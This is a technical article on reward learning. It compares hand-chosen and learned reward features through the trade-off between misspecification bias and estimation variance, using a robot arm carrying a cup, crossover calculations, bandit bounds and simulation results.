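# Hand-chosen or learned reward features: misspecification bias against estimation variance

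## Learning a reward from features

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from evidence they supply, such as choices between options, examples of a task done well, or corrections to a task done badly. The result is a reward function, which scores outcomes or behaviours by how much the person wants them. A robot can then plan the motion with the highest score, and a company can train a chatbot towards answers that score well. Researchers infer reward functions because people find them hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both could drive, but neither was confident of stating exactly how a good driver trades speed against distance from the car ahead, the kerb and pedestrians.

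A designer can choose a few properties for the reward function to depend on and learn only their relative importance from data, or train a neural network on raw sensor readings to learn the properties as well. Which works better depends mostly on how much data there is and whether the designer left out a property that matters.

### A robot arm and a cup

Roboticists often study these questions with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. In the running example of *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm brings a mug down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated an arm that carries a cup past a laptop and a person. In a simpler version, the designer has programmed two measurements, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the person. The user wants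 the cup low, well away from her and upright, but the designer never thought of measuring tilt.

Each of the two measurements is a feature: a measured property of an outcome that enters the reward function. The usual way to combine features is a weighted sum,

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂,

where φ lists the feature values and w lists the weights. A negative weight on distance from the table favours low carries, and a positive weight on distance from the person favours a wide berth. For a whole motion, Losey and colleagues and Merker and colleagues add up the feature values over its successive moments. The designer supplies φ, and the data have to supply w.

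The span of a feature set is the set of all reward functions that are weighted sums of those features. With two features, each reward in the span is given by a pair of weights, and no pair makes the reward depend directly on tilt. In early work on this problem, Abbeel and Ng wrote the true reward as a weighted sum plus a residual, the part that the features miss. They showed that their method then falls short of the demonstrator by at most a constant times the residual's largest magnitude. This bound is reassuring if the user only mildly prefers an upright cup, but it guarantees very little if a spill is what she minds most.

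### From choices and demonstrations to weights

The simplest evidence is a comparison. The user watches two motions, A and B, and says which she prefers. The Bradley-Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities by passing the reward difference through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

As an invented example, suppose the weights w are −2 per metre from the table and +3 per metre from the person. Motion A keeps the cup an average of 0.2 m from the table and 0.8 m from the person, so it scores 2.0. Motion B, at 0.5 m and 0.6 m, scores 0.8. The difference of 1.2 gives A a probability of about 77% of being chosen. Learning starts from the user's actual choices and searches for the weights that make them as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model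 gave to each actual choice. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that trains systems on people's judgements. It also considers noiseless choices, for which a linear program can find the weights.

This model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If two motions have identical distances, but one keeps the cup upright and the other tips it to forty degrees, the reward difference is zero whatever the weights are, so the model predicts an even split. The user picks the upright cup almost every time, yet even a million more comparisons of this kind would leave the prediction at 50%.

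Demonstrations need a more general model, because a person who guides the arm by hand is choosing among all possible motions instead of two. People are commonly assumed to be noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better motions but don't always choose the best one. The probability of a motion is then proportional to exp(βR), where R is the motion's reward and β is a rationality parameter. A person with β = 0 acts at random, and as β goes to infinity the person becomes a perfect optimiser (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with the reward difference multiplied by β. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person is careful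 with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

A single β for the whole task may be too simple. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, because a teacher busy steering the cup around a laptop may pay no attention to how close it passes to the person. The learned weight on that distance is then wrong even though the feature is in the set. Their robot can correct the weight by asking about the features that the demonstrations left unclear. These questions can't fix the omission of the cup's tilt from the feature set, because tilt then has no weight to correct.

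*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), gives the rule that one widely used method follows to fit the reward weights. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals expected under the current model, and fitting stops once the totals agree. If the demonstrator also held the cup level throughout but no feature measures this, the calculation doesn't take it into account.

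Physical corrections work the same way. In the basic update of Losey and colleagues, a push on the arm changes the weights in proportion to the feature totals of the motion the person seems to want minus those of the motion the robot had planned. A push that rights a tipping cup without shifting it changes neither distance, so the weights stay the same. If the push also happens to lift the cup a few centimetres, the weights do change, and the arm starts carrying cups higher. Because people push clumsily, Losey and colleagues also offer a version that updates only the one feature the person most probably meant to change. But this version can only choose among the features on the list, so it would still select height.

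### Two learning curves

Learned features are those a model works out from raw inputs instead of receiving from a designer. For the arm, the raw inputs might be joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score such states directly. They point out that hand-chosen features can be added to the network's inputs, so the network can represent any reward that a weighted sum of those features can.

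A flexible reward model needs a lot of data. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a user who demonstrates that a cup should stay away from a laptop. With a flexible model, a reward for keeping the cup upright or for following curved paths could fit that single demonstration equally well. Ruling out these other explanations takes many varied demonstrations.

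Three sources of error account for the difference between the two routes. One is estimation variance, or estimation error, which comes from fitting a model to a finite, noisy sample. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows with the number of quantities the model must fit. Abbeel and Ng proved that a number of demonstrations proportional to k log(2k/δ) suffices for a given accuracy, where k is the number of features and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. With δ at 5%, going from 2 features to 64 multiplies that number by about 57. The theorem doesn't predict how many demonstrations will be needed in practice, but it shows how much a short list of features can reduce the number that suffices.

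Misspecification bias, or approximation error, is the error that remains even with unlimited data because the model cannot express the true reward. A misspecified model still converges to its best-in-class reward, which for the cup is the best score that can be built from the two distances. The weights in that score may differ from the user's own. If upright carries in the data also tend to be low, the weight on distance from the table will partly reflect her concern about tilt, and the model will predict poorly once low carries are no longer upright.

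The noise floor is the prediction error that no model can remove, because people choose inconsistently or because the inputs lack information. If a user would pick motion A on 77% of occasions, even a model with her exact reward mispredicts 23% of her choices. An accuracy of 75% may therefore be close to the best achievable. Completeness accounts for the noise floor by measuring the share of the achievable reduction in prediction error that a model attains.

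A learning curve plots a model's error on unseen data against the amount of training data. With hand-chosen features, the curve typically drops steeply at first, since a few dozen comparisons can give good estimates of a few weights, and then flattens at the noise floor plus the misspecification bias. With learned features, the curve starts higher because a large network trained on little data fits chance patterns in the sample. This curve falls more slowly but keeps falling after the other has flattened. The crossover point is the amount of data at which the two models are equally accurate, and it can be calculated from how fast estimation variance shrinks and how large the bias is.

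The two curves may never cross. If the true reward lies in the span of the hand-chosen features, their curve flattens at the noise floor, and the network can at best match it. The network can also be biased if it is too small or its inputs are poor. The number of comparisons on the horizontal axis doesn't show what those comparisons cover, and a network learns nothing about tilt from a thousand comparisons in which the cup never tips.

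### Three failures that look alike

When a reward model stops improving, designers tend to say that it "lacks a feature". This can refer to any of three faults, and learned features fix only two of them.

The reward can have the wrong functional form even when the robot measures the right feature accurately. Suppose the user likes the cup about ten centimetres above the table, since lower risks a knock and higher risks a long fall. With a single weight on this distance, the reward can only rise or fall steadily with height, so it can't peak at ten centimetres. A designer who suspects this can add squared distance as a feature. A network that takes the same two distances as inputs can learn the curve without that extra feature.

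Tilt is a missing feature, meaning a property the person cares about that the feature set cannot express, though the raw inputs may contain it. In the simulation of Merker and colleagues, the stored motions include the rotation of every joint, and uprightness can be calculated easily from those rotations. A more powerful model on top of the old features does not help, because any function of the two distances gives the same reward to two motions with the same pair of distances. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues stress that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them. To capture tilt, the network has to take the joint angles as input, or somebody has to teach or program the feature.

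A missing input is information that the person used but nobody recorded. Suppose a user tolerates some tilt when the cup is half empty and none when it is full, and the arm cannot sense how full it is. Her choices are consistent, but she seems to change her mind in the data. Economists have long built choice models on this idea. Rawat and Rust explain that in those models each person always takes the option that is best for them, and the choices look random only because the observer sees part of what the person sees. The resulting probabilities have the same exponential form as those of the noisily rational model. No network of any size can recover fullness from records that contain no trace of it, so a missing input raises the noise floor for every model, and the remedy is to add a sensor.

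Inputs can also be inaccurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that must estimate the state of its surroundings and sometimes does so incorrectly. These mistakes add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual finite-sample term.

These faults are hard to tell apart using the weighted-sum model alone, because they all lower the best-fitting β, which makes the user look careless. Comparing models can help separate them. If a flexible function of the same features predicts new choices better, the form was wrong. If only a model with access to the raw inputs does better, a feature was missing. If neither does better, an input may be missing, the user may be inconsistent, or the flexible models may not have had enough data.

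### From hand-chosen features to neural networks

Inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from observed behaviour, began with very small problems. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stored the reward as a table when the number of states was finite, and used linear approximation when it might be infinite. A table could not list a reward for every position of a robot arm, for example, because there are infinitely many.

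Weighted sums also had a mathematical advantage. Abbeel and Ng showed that if a learner's expected feature totals are close to the demonstrator's, it will score nearly as well as the demonstrator under any weights of bounded size, so it doesn't need to identify the true weights. Driving, one of their test tasks, also suited the approach, because an engineer can list what matters on a road far more easily than say how much each item matters.

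Listing the features turned out to be the weak point. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues say that an exhaustive list is impossible for most real tasks, and that defining even one complex feature can take long trial and error. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues published in 2016, replaced hand-made features with a neural network and worked on continuous control tasks. Later work learned much larger models where data were plentiful. Rawat and Rust report that a route-preference model for Google Maps had 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

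A person teaching a robot in her kitchen supplies nothing like that. Merker and colleagues' simulated teacher gives ten demonstrations before the questions start, and their reward is still a weighted sum of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also uses a weighted sum, and notes that it works when the right features are available but assumes that someone specified them before deployment. The features no longer have to come from a designer's list, since Merker and colleagues allow for features that are made by hand, learned, or proposed by a language model from a description of the task.

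## What theory says about the crossover point

A designer with a short feature list and a few hundred comparisons has to decide whether a richer model would predict better. When both models are weighted sums, a short calculation gives the answer, which depends on how much of the reward the short list misses, how many extra weights the richer model has to fit, and how much information each comparison provides about a weight.

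### Splitting the error

Excess error is the error of a fitted model above that of the true model, so it leaves out the noise floor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, split it by inserting the best model in the class:

L(f̂) − L(f\*) = [L(f̂) − L(f_F)] + [L(f_F) − L(f\*)].

Here L is the expected loss on new choices, f̂ is the fitted model, f\* is the truth, and f_F is the best-in-class model. The first bracket is the estimation variance and the second is the misspecification bias. The equation holds for any model because it only adds and subtracts L(f_F). Deriving a crossover point from it requires a specific kind of model and measure of error.

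Suppose D features describe the true reward exactly, and the designer chose d of them. For each comparison, let x be the list of all D feature differences between the two motions, and let z be the d differences that the designer's features record. The true reward difference is θ·x, where θ lists the true weights. Error here means the squared gap between predicted and true reward differences, averaged over comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, use the same measure on the training comparisons. If w̄ stands for the best-in-class weights and ŵ for the fitted ones, then

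E[(ŵ·z − θ·x)²] = E[(w̄·z − θ·x)²] + E[((ŵ − w̄)·z)²].

The cross term from expanding the square is zero because whatever w̄ leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the features in z. Otherwise, different weights would fit better. This is exact for least squares and approximately true for a logistic model when reward differences are small. The first term on the right is the bias, b², which doesn't depend on the number of comparisons n.

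The second term is the variance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that when the true reward is linear and n is large, the maximum-likelihood weights scatter around the true ones with a covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by n. The Fisher information measures how much a comparison reveals about the weights. If one option wins with probability p, the comparison contributes p(1 − p) times the products of its feature differences. When the two options are nearly equally good, p(1 − p) is about 1/4. If the feature differences are also uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, each weight has a variance of about 4/n, so the errors in d weights add about 4d/n to the expected squared error of a predicted reward difference. Correlated features give the same total if new comparisons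 resemble the old ones, because the weights are most uncertain in directions where the comparisons vary little.

Write σ² for this constant of about 4. The hand-chosen model then has an error of about b² + σ²d/n. The model with all D features has no bias and an error of about σ²D/n. The two are equal at

n\* = σ²(D − d)/b².

Proven bounds support the way this formula scales, but not its constant. Yao and colleagues give d/n as the best rate that any method can guarantee for a linear reward without further assumptions. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already proved tight upper and lower bounds for the case where every item has its own score. The finite-sample bound of Zhu and colleagues is also proportional to d/n, but with an extra factor of 1/γ², where γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks exponentially as the permitted rewards grow. This factor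 is at least 16 and reaches about 3,200 if the limits on feature size and weight size multiply to 4. The bound guarantees that learning eventually works, but a designer can't use it to plan a study.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related rate for policies trained on a reward. The trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, as one would expect from a squared error that falls as 1/n. This proof, too, assumes that the true reward is linear, and its learner sees the true rewards instead of comparisons.

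### Four features against 204

Let the designer have four features and the richer set 204, and let b² be 0.1. The formula gives n\* = 4 × 200 / 0.1 = 8,000 comparisons. If the four features miss only a tenth as much, the crossover moves out to 80,000. If b² is 0.1 but the richer set has only ten extra features, it drops to 400. Substituting each n\* back into the two error formulas confirms the arithmetic:

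| Bias b² | Extra features | n\* | Error with 4 features | Error with all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 8,000 | 0.1 + 16/8,000 = 0.102 | 816/8,000 = 0.102 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 80,000 | 0.01 + 16/80,000 = 0.0102 | 816/80,000 = 0.0102 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 400 | 0.1 + 16/400 = 0.14 | 56/400 = 0.14 |

Choosing the wrong model greatly increases the error on either side of the crossover. In the first case, with 2,000 comparisons, the short list has an error of 0.108 and the long one has an error of 0.408. With 80,000 comparisons, the short list's error is still 0.100, while the long one's falls to 0.010.

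A bias of 0.1 is small and results from leaving out a single feature with a weight of about 0.32 that is uncorrelated with the others. When two options differ by one standard deviation in that feature and are otherwise equal, the person picks the better one 58% of the time. With b² at 0.01, this falls to 52.5%. The crossover comes at 8,000 comparisons only because nobody knows which of the 200 candidate features matters. If the designer could name the missing feature and add only that, D − d would be 1 and the crossover would come at 40 comparisons.

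The crossover point n\* is also higher when users choose carelessly. Halving the rationality parameter β halves every reward difference that the choices reveal, so b² falls to a quarter. Because σ² stays near 4, n\* quadruples.

These numbers assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the richer feature set can represent the true reward, new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones, and most choices are close to even. Lopsided comparisons provide less information. At a reward difference of 2, p(1 − p) is 0.105, which would raise σ² to about 9.5. The calculation also requires n to be several times D. With fewer comparisons than features, a weighted sum can usually fit every choice perfectly, and the maximum-likelihood weights then grow without limit. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevents this but introduces its own bias, which *Preference-Based Reward Learning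 under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* lists as a separate term in its error bound.

Regularisation also makes the choice between the two models less stark. Suppose the designer keeps the four trusted features, adds the other 200, and shrinks only the 200 new weights towards zero. Let v = 4 × 200/n be the variance that those weights would add without shrinkage. With uncorrelated features and the best possible amount of shrinkage, they contribute b²v/(b² + v) to the error, which is smaller than both b² and v. At 8,000 comparisons the total error is then 0.052, about half that of either model in the table. The best amount of shrinkage depends on b², which the designer has to estimate, for instance by trying several penalties on comparisons held back from fitting. Even so, the designer can keep the trusted features beyond n\*, which marks the point where the best shrinkage starts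 to leave the new weights at more than half their estimated size.

### When D is the wrong number

A neural network has to learn its features along with their weights, so its error can fall more slowly than 1/n. A classical result in nonparametric statistics covers smooth functions of m inputs with s bounded derivatives. The best squared error that a method can guarantee for all such functions falls as n^(−2s/(2s+m)). With s = 2, the exponent is −2/3 for two inputs and −1/4 for twelve. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice the data for a weighted sum, 2.8 times for a smooth function of two inputs and 16 times for one of twelve. The crossover also becomes much more sensitive to the bias. Cutting b² by a factor of ten multiplies n\* by about 10 for a weighted sum, 32 for two inputs and 10,000 for twelve.

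These rates describe the hardest smooth functions. A reward that depends on twelve joint readings only through tilt and two distances is much simpler, and a suitable network can exploit that. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for deep networks trained on pairwise comparisons, which it proposes as a remedy for misspecified linear rewards. In its analysis, the designer has to choose an architecture that balances the two errors. Its bounds are tighter when few comparisons are close to even, because small errors in the learned reward then seldom change which option ranks higher. But near-even comparisons are the most informative about the weights, so the best data for estimating a reward aren't necessarily the data on which the better option is easiest to predict.

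A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much data it needs. Wang and colleagues used a network with five layers of 100 neurons and about 50,000 parameters. Substituting 50,000 for D − d, with b² at 0.1, would put the crossover at 2 million comparisons. The network's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a textbook measure of complexity that grows with the parameter count, was about 3 million, more than their largest sample. They therefore also bound the estimation error using the size of the weights in each layer. This bound depends on the number of inputs only through the square root of its logarithm, and a designer can keep the weights small by penalising them, whereas the architecture fixes the parameter count. Their simulated learning curves fall at much smaller sample sizes than either bound would require.

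Bounds based on weight size have a weakness too, because the layers' norms multiply. Five layers with a norm of 2 contribute a factor of 32, and five with a norm of 4 contribute 1,024. Both kinds of bound also shrink only as 1/√n, up to logarithms, because they don't assume that the model class contains the truth. They are useful for showing what a designer can control, which in practice means depth, width and penalties. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2018), an earlier paper under the same main title, describes tuning these as a search for the complexity that minimizes the sum of the two errors.

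For model classes that do contain the truth, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) recovers the faster rate. The squared error of the fitted choice probabilities is of order log N/n, where the covering number N is how many functions one needs so that every function in the class lies within 1/n of one of them. For D bounded weights, log N is roughly D log n, so the error is again D/n, up to a logarithmic factor. One can therefore think of D in the crossover formula as a stand-in for log N. A network with many parameters can have a modest covering number if its weights are tightly restricted.

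Sparsity is the assumption that reduces D most. A reward is k-sparse if only k of the D candidate features have non-zero weights. Yao and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed error then falls from order D/n to order k log(D/k)/n. If five of 204 features matter, k log D is about 27, and replacing 204 with 27 would move the crossover from 8,000 comparisons to about 900. This figure is only indicative, because the theorems give the rate but not the exact constant. With the values they report for the Bradley-Terry model, the constant in their upper bound is about 1,280, compared with 4 in the calculation above.

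The method that attains the best rate fits a separate model to every possible subset of k features. Choosing five features out of 204 this way takes 2.8 billion fits. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Its error is of order k log D/n if the feature differences meet a condition on their covariance matrix. Otherwise, Yao and colleagues guarantee only the square root of that rate. The reward also has to depend on only a few of the available features. A designer's list of physical measurements may well satisfy this. For language models, Yao and colleagues use the outputs of the last hidden layer as features, and nothing ensures that a concern such as politeness is captured by only a few of them.

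Relaxing the assumption about how people choose can increase estimation error more than adding features does. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2017 paper, compares parametric models such as Bradley-Terry with a broader class that requires only a consistent ordering of the choice probabilities. Suppose a user compares each motion only with one reference motion. Under Bradley-Terry, how often motions A and B each beat the reference determines how often A would beat B. The broader class allows many values for that rate, and more comparisons with the reference don't narrow them down. The paper proves that for many such patterns of comparison, the worst-case error for the broader class stays above a constant, while parametric models converge whenever a chain of comparisons links all the items. A flexible model may therefore never become more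 accurate than the simple one, however much of this data is available.

### What a misspecified model converges to

The cross-entropy loss determines which reward is best in class. If a person chooses the first of two options with probability p and a model predicts q, the model's expected loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Only the divergence depends on the model, so maximum likelihood converges to the reward in the span that minimises the total divergence, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

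Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward, and the set of rewards it can imply corresponds to the span. The limit depends on the comparison counts if the true reward is outside that set, but not if it is inside, because one reward then makes every divergence zero.

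They give a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is the best. The model can only express rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit matches their true difference of 1 by setting α close to 1. The model then gives the first response about an 88% chance of being preferred to the second, when the true probability is 27%. This happens even with unlimited comparisons generated from the true reward, so sampling error is not the cause.

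Spreading the comparisons evenly over the three pairs helps only partly. Minimising the total divergence then gives an α of about −0.43. The second response correctly ranks first, and its modelled probability of being preferred to the first response is 70%, close to the true 73%. But the third response now ranks above the first, which is also wrong. With a single adjustable number, the model can't rank every pair correctly, so the data collector's choice of pairs determines which error it makes.

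Omitting a feature can distort the weights on the others. Suppose a user cares only about the cup's height above the table and its tilt, both measured in standard deviations, with true weights of −0.2 and −0.4, but the designer records only height. For small reward differences, the weight on height converges to −0.2 + ρ × (−0.4), where ρ is the correlation between differences in height and differences in tilt. If ρ is 0.5, the learned weight is −0.4, twice the true weight. If ρ is −0.5, it is zero. If ρ is −0.8, it is +0.12, and the robot favours carrying the cup higher. With several recorded features, each one's weight shifts by the missing feature's weight times that recorded feature's coefficient in a regression of the missing feature on all the recorded ones.

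Height helps predict the user's choices as long as it varies with tilt, so this shift isn't a defect of the fitting method. The weight becomes misleading when someone interprets it as a measure of what she wants.

In a logistic model, unlike in ordinary least squares, omitting a feature distorts the other weights even when that feature is uncorrelated with everything else. Suppose the recorded features favour motion A by a reward difference of 1, which alone would make A win 73% of the time. Tilt, which nobody records, adds 2 to that difference in half the comparisons and subtracts 2 in the other half. A then wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. Fitting that 61% without tilt gives a reward difference of only 0.45. Averaging over a hidden influence always flattens the logistic curve, so the weights on the recorded features shrink.

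If the missing contribution follows a normal distribution with variance τ² and is independent of the recorded features, all their weights shrink by a factor of roughly √(1 + πτ²/8). The factor is 1.6 for a standard deviation of 2, but only about 1.02 for the b² of 0.1 in the worked example, so the crossover there barely moves. Because all the recorded weights shrink by the same factor, their ratios stay the same and the ranking of motions does not change. The shrinkage matters when the designer adds the learned reward to a term on a fixed scale, such as a programmed penalty for energy use, because the penalty then counts for more than it should.

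### The bias depends on which comparisons were asked

The bias b² is an average over comparisons, so it depends on both the feature set and the questions asked. In the cup example, with height recorded and tilt omitted, b² is 0.16 × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between height and tilt. If the two are uncorrelated, b² is 0.16. If the robot shows the user motions in which low carries are nearly always upright, so that ρ is 0.9, b² falls to about 0.03. The predicted crossover against a set with 200 extra features then moves from 5,000 comparisons to about 26,000. A designer who looks only at predictive accuracy on such comparisons would reasonably conclude that the short list is good enough.

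The robot then optimises the learned reward. With ρ at 0.9, the weight on height converged to −0.56, so the robot looks for the lowest carry and ignores tilt, which the model omits. Suppose that among the motions it now considers, tilt varies as much as before but independently of height. The weight on height is wrong by 0.36 and the weight on tilt by 0.4, so the squared error is 0.36² + 0.4² = 0.29. That is almost ten times the error on the training comparisons, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. The error could be even larger in practice, because the robot may reach tilts that no training motion contained.

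Adding features doesn't solve this unless the training comparisons vary them separately. If height and tilt always changed together, the comparisons couldn't be used to determine how to divide the weight between them. The lower bound of Yao and colleagues therefore depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared options differ, not on the number of features.

Poor coverage can make even a correctly specified model fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions and a truly linear reward. The action that looks best under the fitted reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons, n. They propose a pessimistic learner that scores each policy using the weights least favourable to it among those plausible given the data, so actions with poorly covered features score low. In the same problem, this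 learner's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

Pessimism only guards against uncertainty about features on the list, though. The robot that records height alone has seen many low carries, so its reward estimates for them have little uncertainty, and it would apply no discount to a low carry that spills the coffee. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a learner could ask about pairs whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover poorly, but this rule would also miss tilt because tilt isn't on the list.

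### Searching for the best option

When a system searches for the highest-scoring option, its largest error can matter more than its average error. Linear bandit theory studies this situation. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward, and in the linear version it predicts rewards as weighted sums of known features. Misspecification means the best weighted sum is off by up to ε for some actions. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) compares this problem with ordinary prediction, where new actions come from the same distribution as the training data. The average squared error in ordinary prediction is of order d/n + ε², much like the decomposition above, but the guarantee for the single best action is much weaker.

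Suppose the learner wants an action whose reward is within δ of the best. Lattimore and colleagues show that, for δ not far above ε, some feature sets require any method to make at least ½exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) queries. With 801 features and δ = 2ε, that is about 36 billion. The proof uses a problem with one good action among a huge number of worthless ones. In d dimensions there is room for exponentially many feature vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. Some choice of weights therefore gives the good action its true reward and every other action a reward within ε of zero. This makes the true rewards almost linear, yet trying one action reveals next to nothing about the others. Drawing feature vectors at random from a sphere produces such a feature set with reasonable probability.

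Far fewer queries are enough if the learner can accept a loss slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)). It then needs at most about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen queries, however many actions there are. That is 21 queries and a loss of 7.7ε for four features, and about 1,400 queries and a loss of 42ε for 204 features. The loss grows with √d because small errors in the queried rewards can add up when the learner predicts the reward of an action it hasn't tried, an effect that well-chosen queries limit but can't remove.

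By these figures, a model with fewer features amplifies its errors less, but dropping features usually raises ε, so a shorter list doesn't automatically mean a smaller loss. When the learner keeps acting for n rounds, Lattimore and colleagues bound its total loss by a constant times √(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n, where k is the number of actions. As n grows, the first term becomes negligible per round, but the second, which is the analogue of b², does not.

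According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), when the weights aren't sparse, methods that use a feasible number of samples can at best achieve a loss of order ε√d. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves that the same amplification can occur when actions also affect later situations, as a robot's do. All these guarantees cover the worst case in a broad class of problems, and they assume that the learner observes rewards directly, which gives it more information than comparisons would. They therefore don't give the expected loss for a particular robot or chatbot.

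*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows the limits of hedging by using the features only where they work. Any method with the best guarantee on perfectly linear problems must, on some misspecified problem, keep losing reward at a constant rate for as long as it runs. The paper's algorithm does well when the rewards are exactly linear, and estimates each action separately when they are clearly not. This works if the departures from linearity are large and affect many actions. A few isolated exceptions are harder to notice, and a user who minds tilt only when the cup is almost full could produce such exceptions.

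Misspecification doesn't always lead to bad decisions. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) derives conditions under which the loss per round of standard linear methods shrinks towards zero even though no weighted sum matches the true rewards. In the three-response example with evenly spread comparisons, the fitted rewards were wrong and two responses were in the wrong order. The best response still came first, so a system that only has to pick one response would have chosen correctly.

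## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The crossover formula depends on the bias term b², which nobody can measure from a real person's choices alone. If a model mispredicts 30% of a user's choices, the experimenter sees only the total error from noise, bias and variance. Collecting more data removes the variance, but separating noise from bias requires knowing how accurately a perfect model would predict those choices.

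In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward function and generates the choices from it, so they can calculate the noise floor from the true choice probabilities. The bias is the model's error above that floor after fitting to a very large sample, and any further error at a smaller sample size is variance. If the floor is 12% and a model mispredicts 30% of choices after 500 examples but 25% after a very large number, the bias is 13 percentage points and the variance at 500 examples is 5.

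### A linear logit against a five-layer network

Wang and colleagues simulated people choosing between two options, using samples of 100 to 1,000,000 choices and either 20 or 50 variables. They fitted two models to each sample. One was a binary logit, which passes a weighted sum of the variables through the logistic function. The other was their neural network, which had five layers of 100 neurons. They kept the network's architecture and training settings the same at every sample size.

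They measured two kinds of error. Prediction loss is the share of choices that a model gets wrong. Interpretation loss, as they call it, is the average squared gap between the model's choice probabilities and the true ones, which are known only in a simulation. Transport planners care about interpretation loss because they use the slopes of these probabilities to work out, for example, how much travellers would pay to save an hour.

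In the simplest case, the true reward was a weighted sum of all the variables, which the logit can express exactly. Each weight was set at random to +1 or −1. If the variables are independent and have unit variance, even a model with the true weights mispredicts about 12% of choices with 20 variables and 8% with 50. Neither the logit nor the network is biased here, so all their error above this floor is variance. The logit did slightly better throughout, but the network came close to the floor at about 10,000 choices, which is surprisingly early for a model with roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the logit.

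Wang and colleagues then added the square of every variable to the true reward, but gave both models only the original variables. The logit stopped improving after about 1,000 choices, still well above the floor. The network did better even with relatively small samples, although it needed 100,000 to 1,000,000 choices to converge. When they plotted the probability of a choice against one variable, the logit's curve had the wrong shape at every sample size, because one weight per variable can't produce a peak.

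The logit was at a very large disadvantage in this case. Suppose the variables are independent standard normals and all the weights are still +1 or −1. With 20 variables, the linear terms then contribute 20 to the variance of the reward and the squared terms contribute 40. Because a standard normal variable is uncorrelated with its own square, the best weighted sum of the original variables misses two-thirds of the reward's variance, and even a fairly inaccurate network could do better.

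A designer who suspected curvature could also have added the squares to the logit, giving it 40 weights instead of 20 and no bias. Since estimation variance grows in proportion to the number of weights, this logit would have settled after roughly 2,000 choices, far sooner than the network. Wang and colleagues didn't run this version, so their result shows what a network gains over a designer who never considered curvature. The network would gain much less over a designer who tried a few obvious transformations.

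In the hardest case, the true reward also included the product of every pair of variables, and Wang and colleagues hid 5 of the 20 variables, or 20 of the 50, from both models. Hiding a variable also hides every product that includes it, so the models lost 95 of the 230 terms in the smaller problem and 830 of the 1,325 in the larger one. Both models' errors now levelled off above the floor, though the network still predicted better. With 10,000 to 100,000 choices, the network also recovered the bell-shaped relationship between the choice probability and a variable it had been given.

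Wang and colleagues count the network's remaining error as approximation error because they compare it with the lowest error achievable when all the variables are available. For someone who has only the recorded data, the lowest achievable error is higher because the hidden variables are missing.

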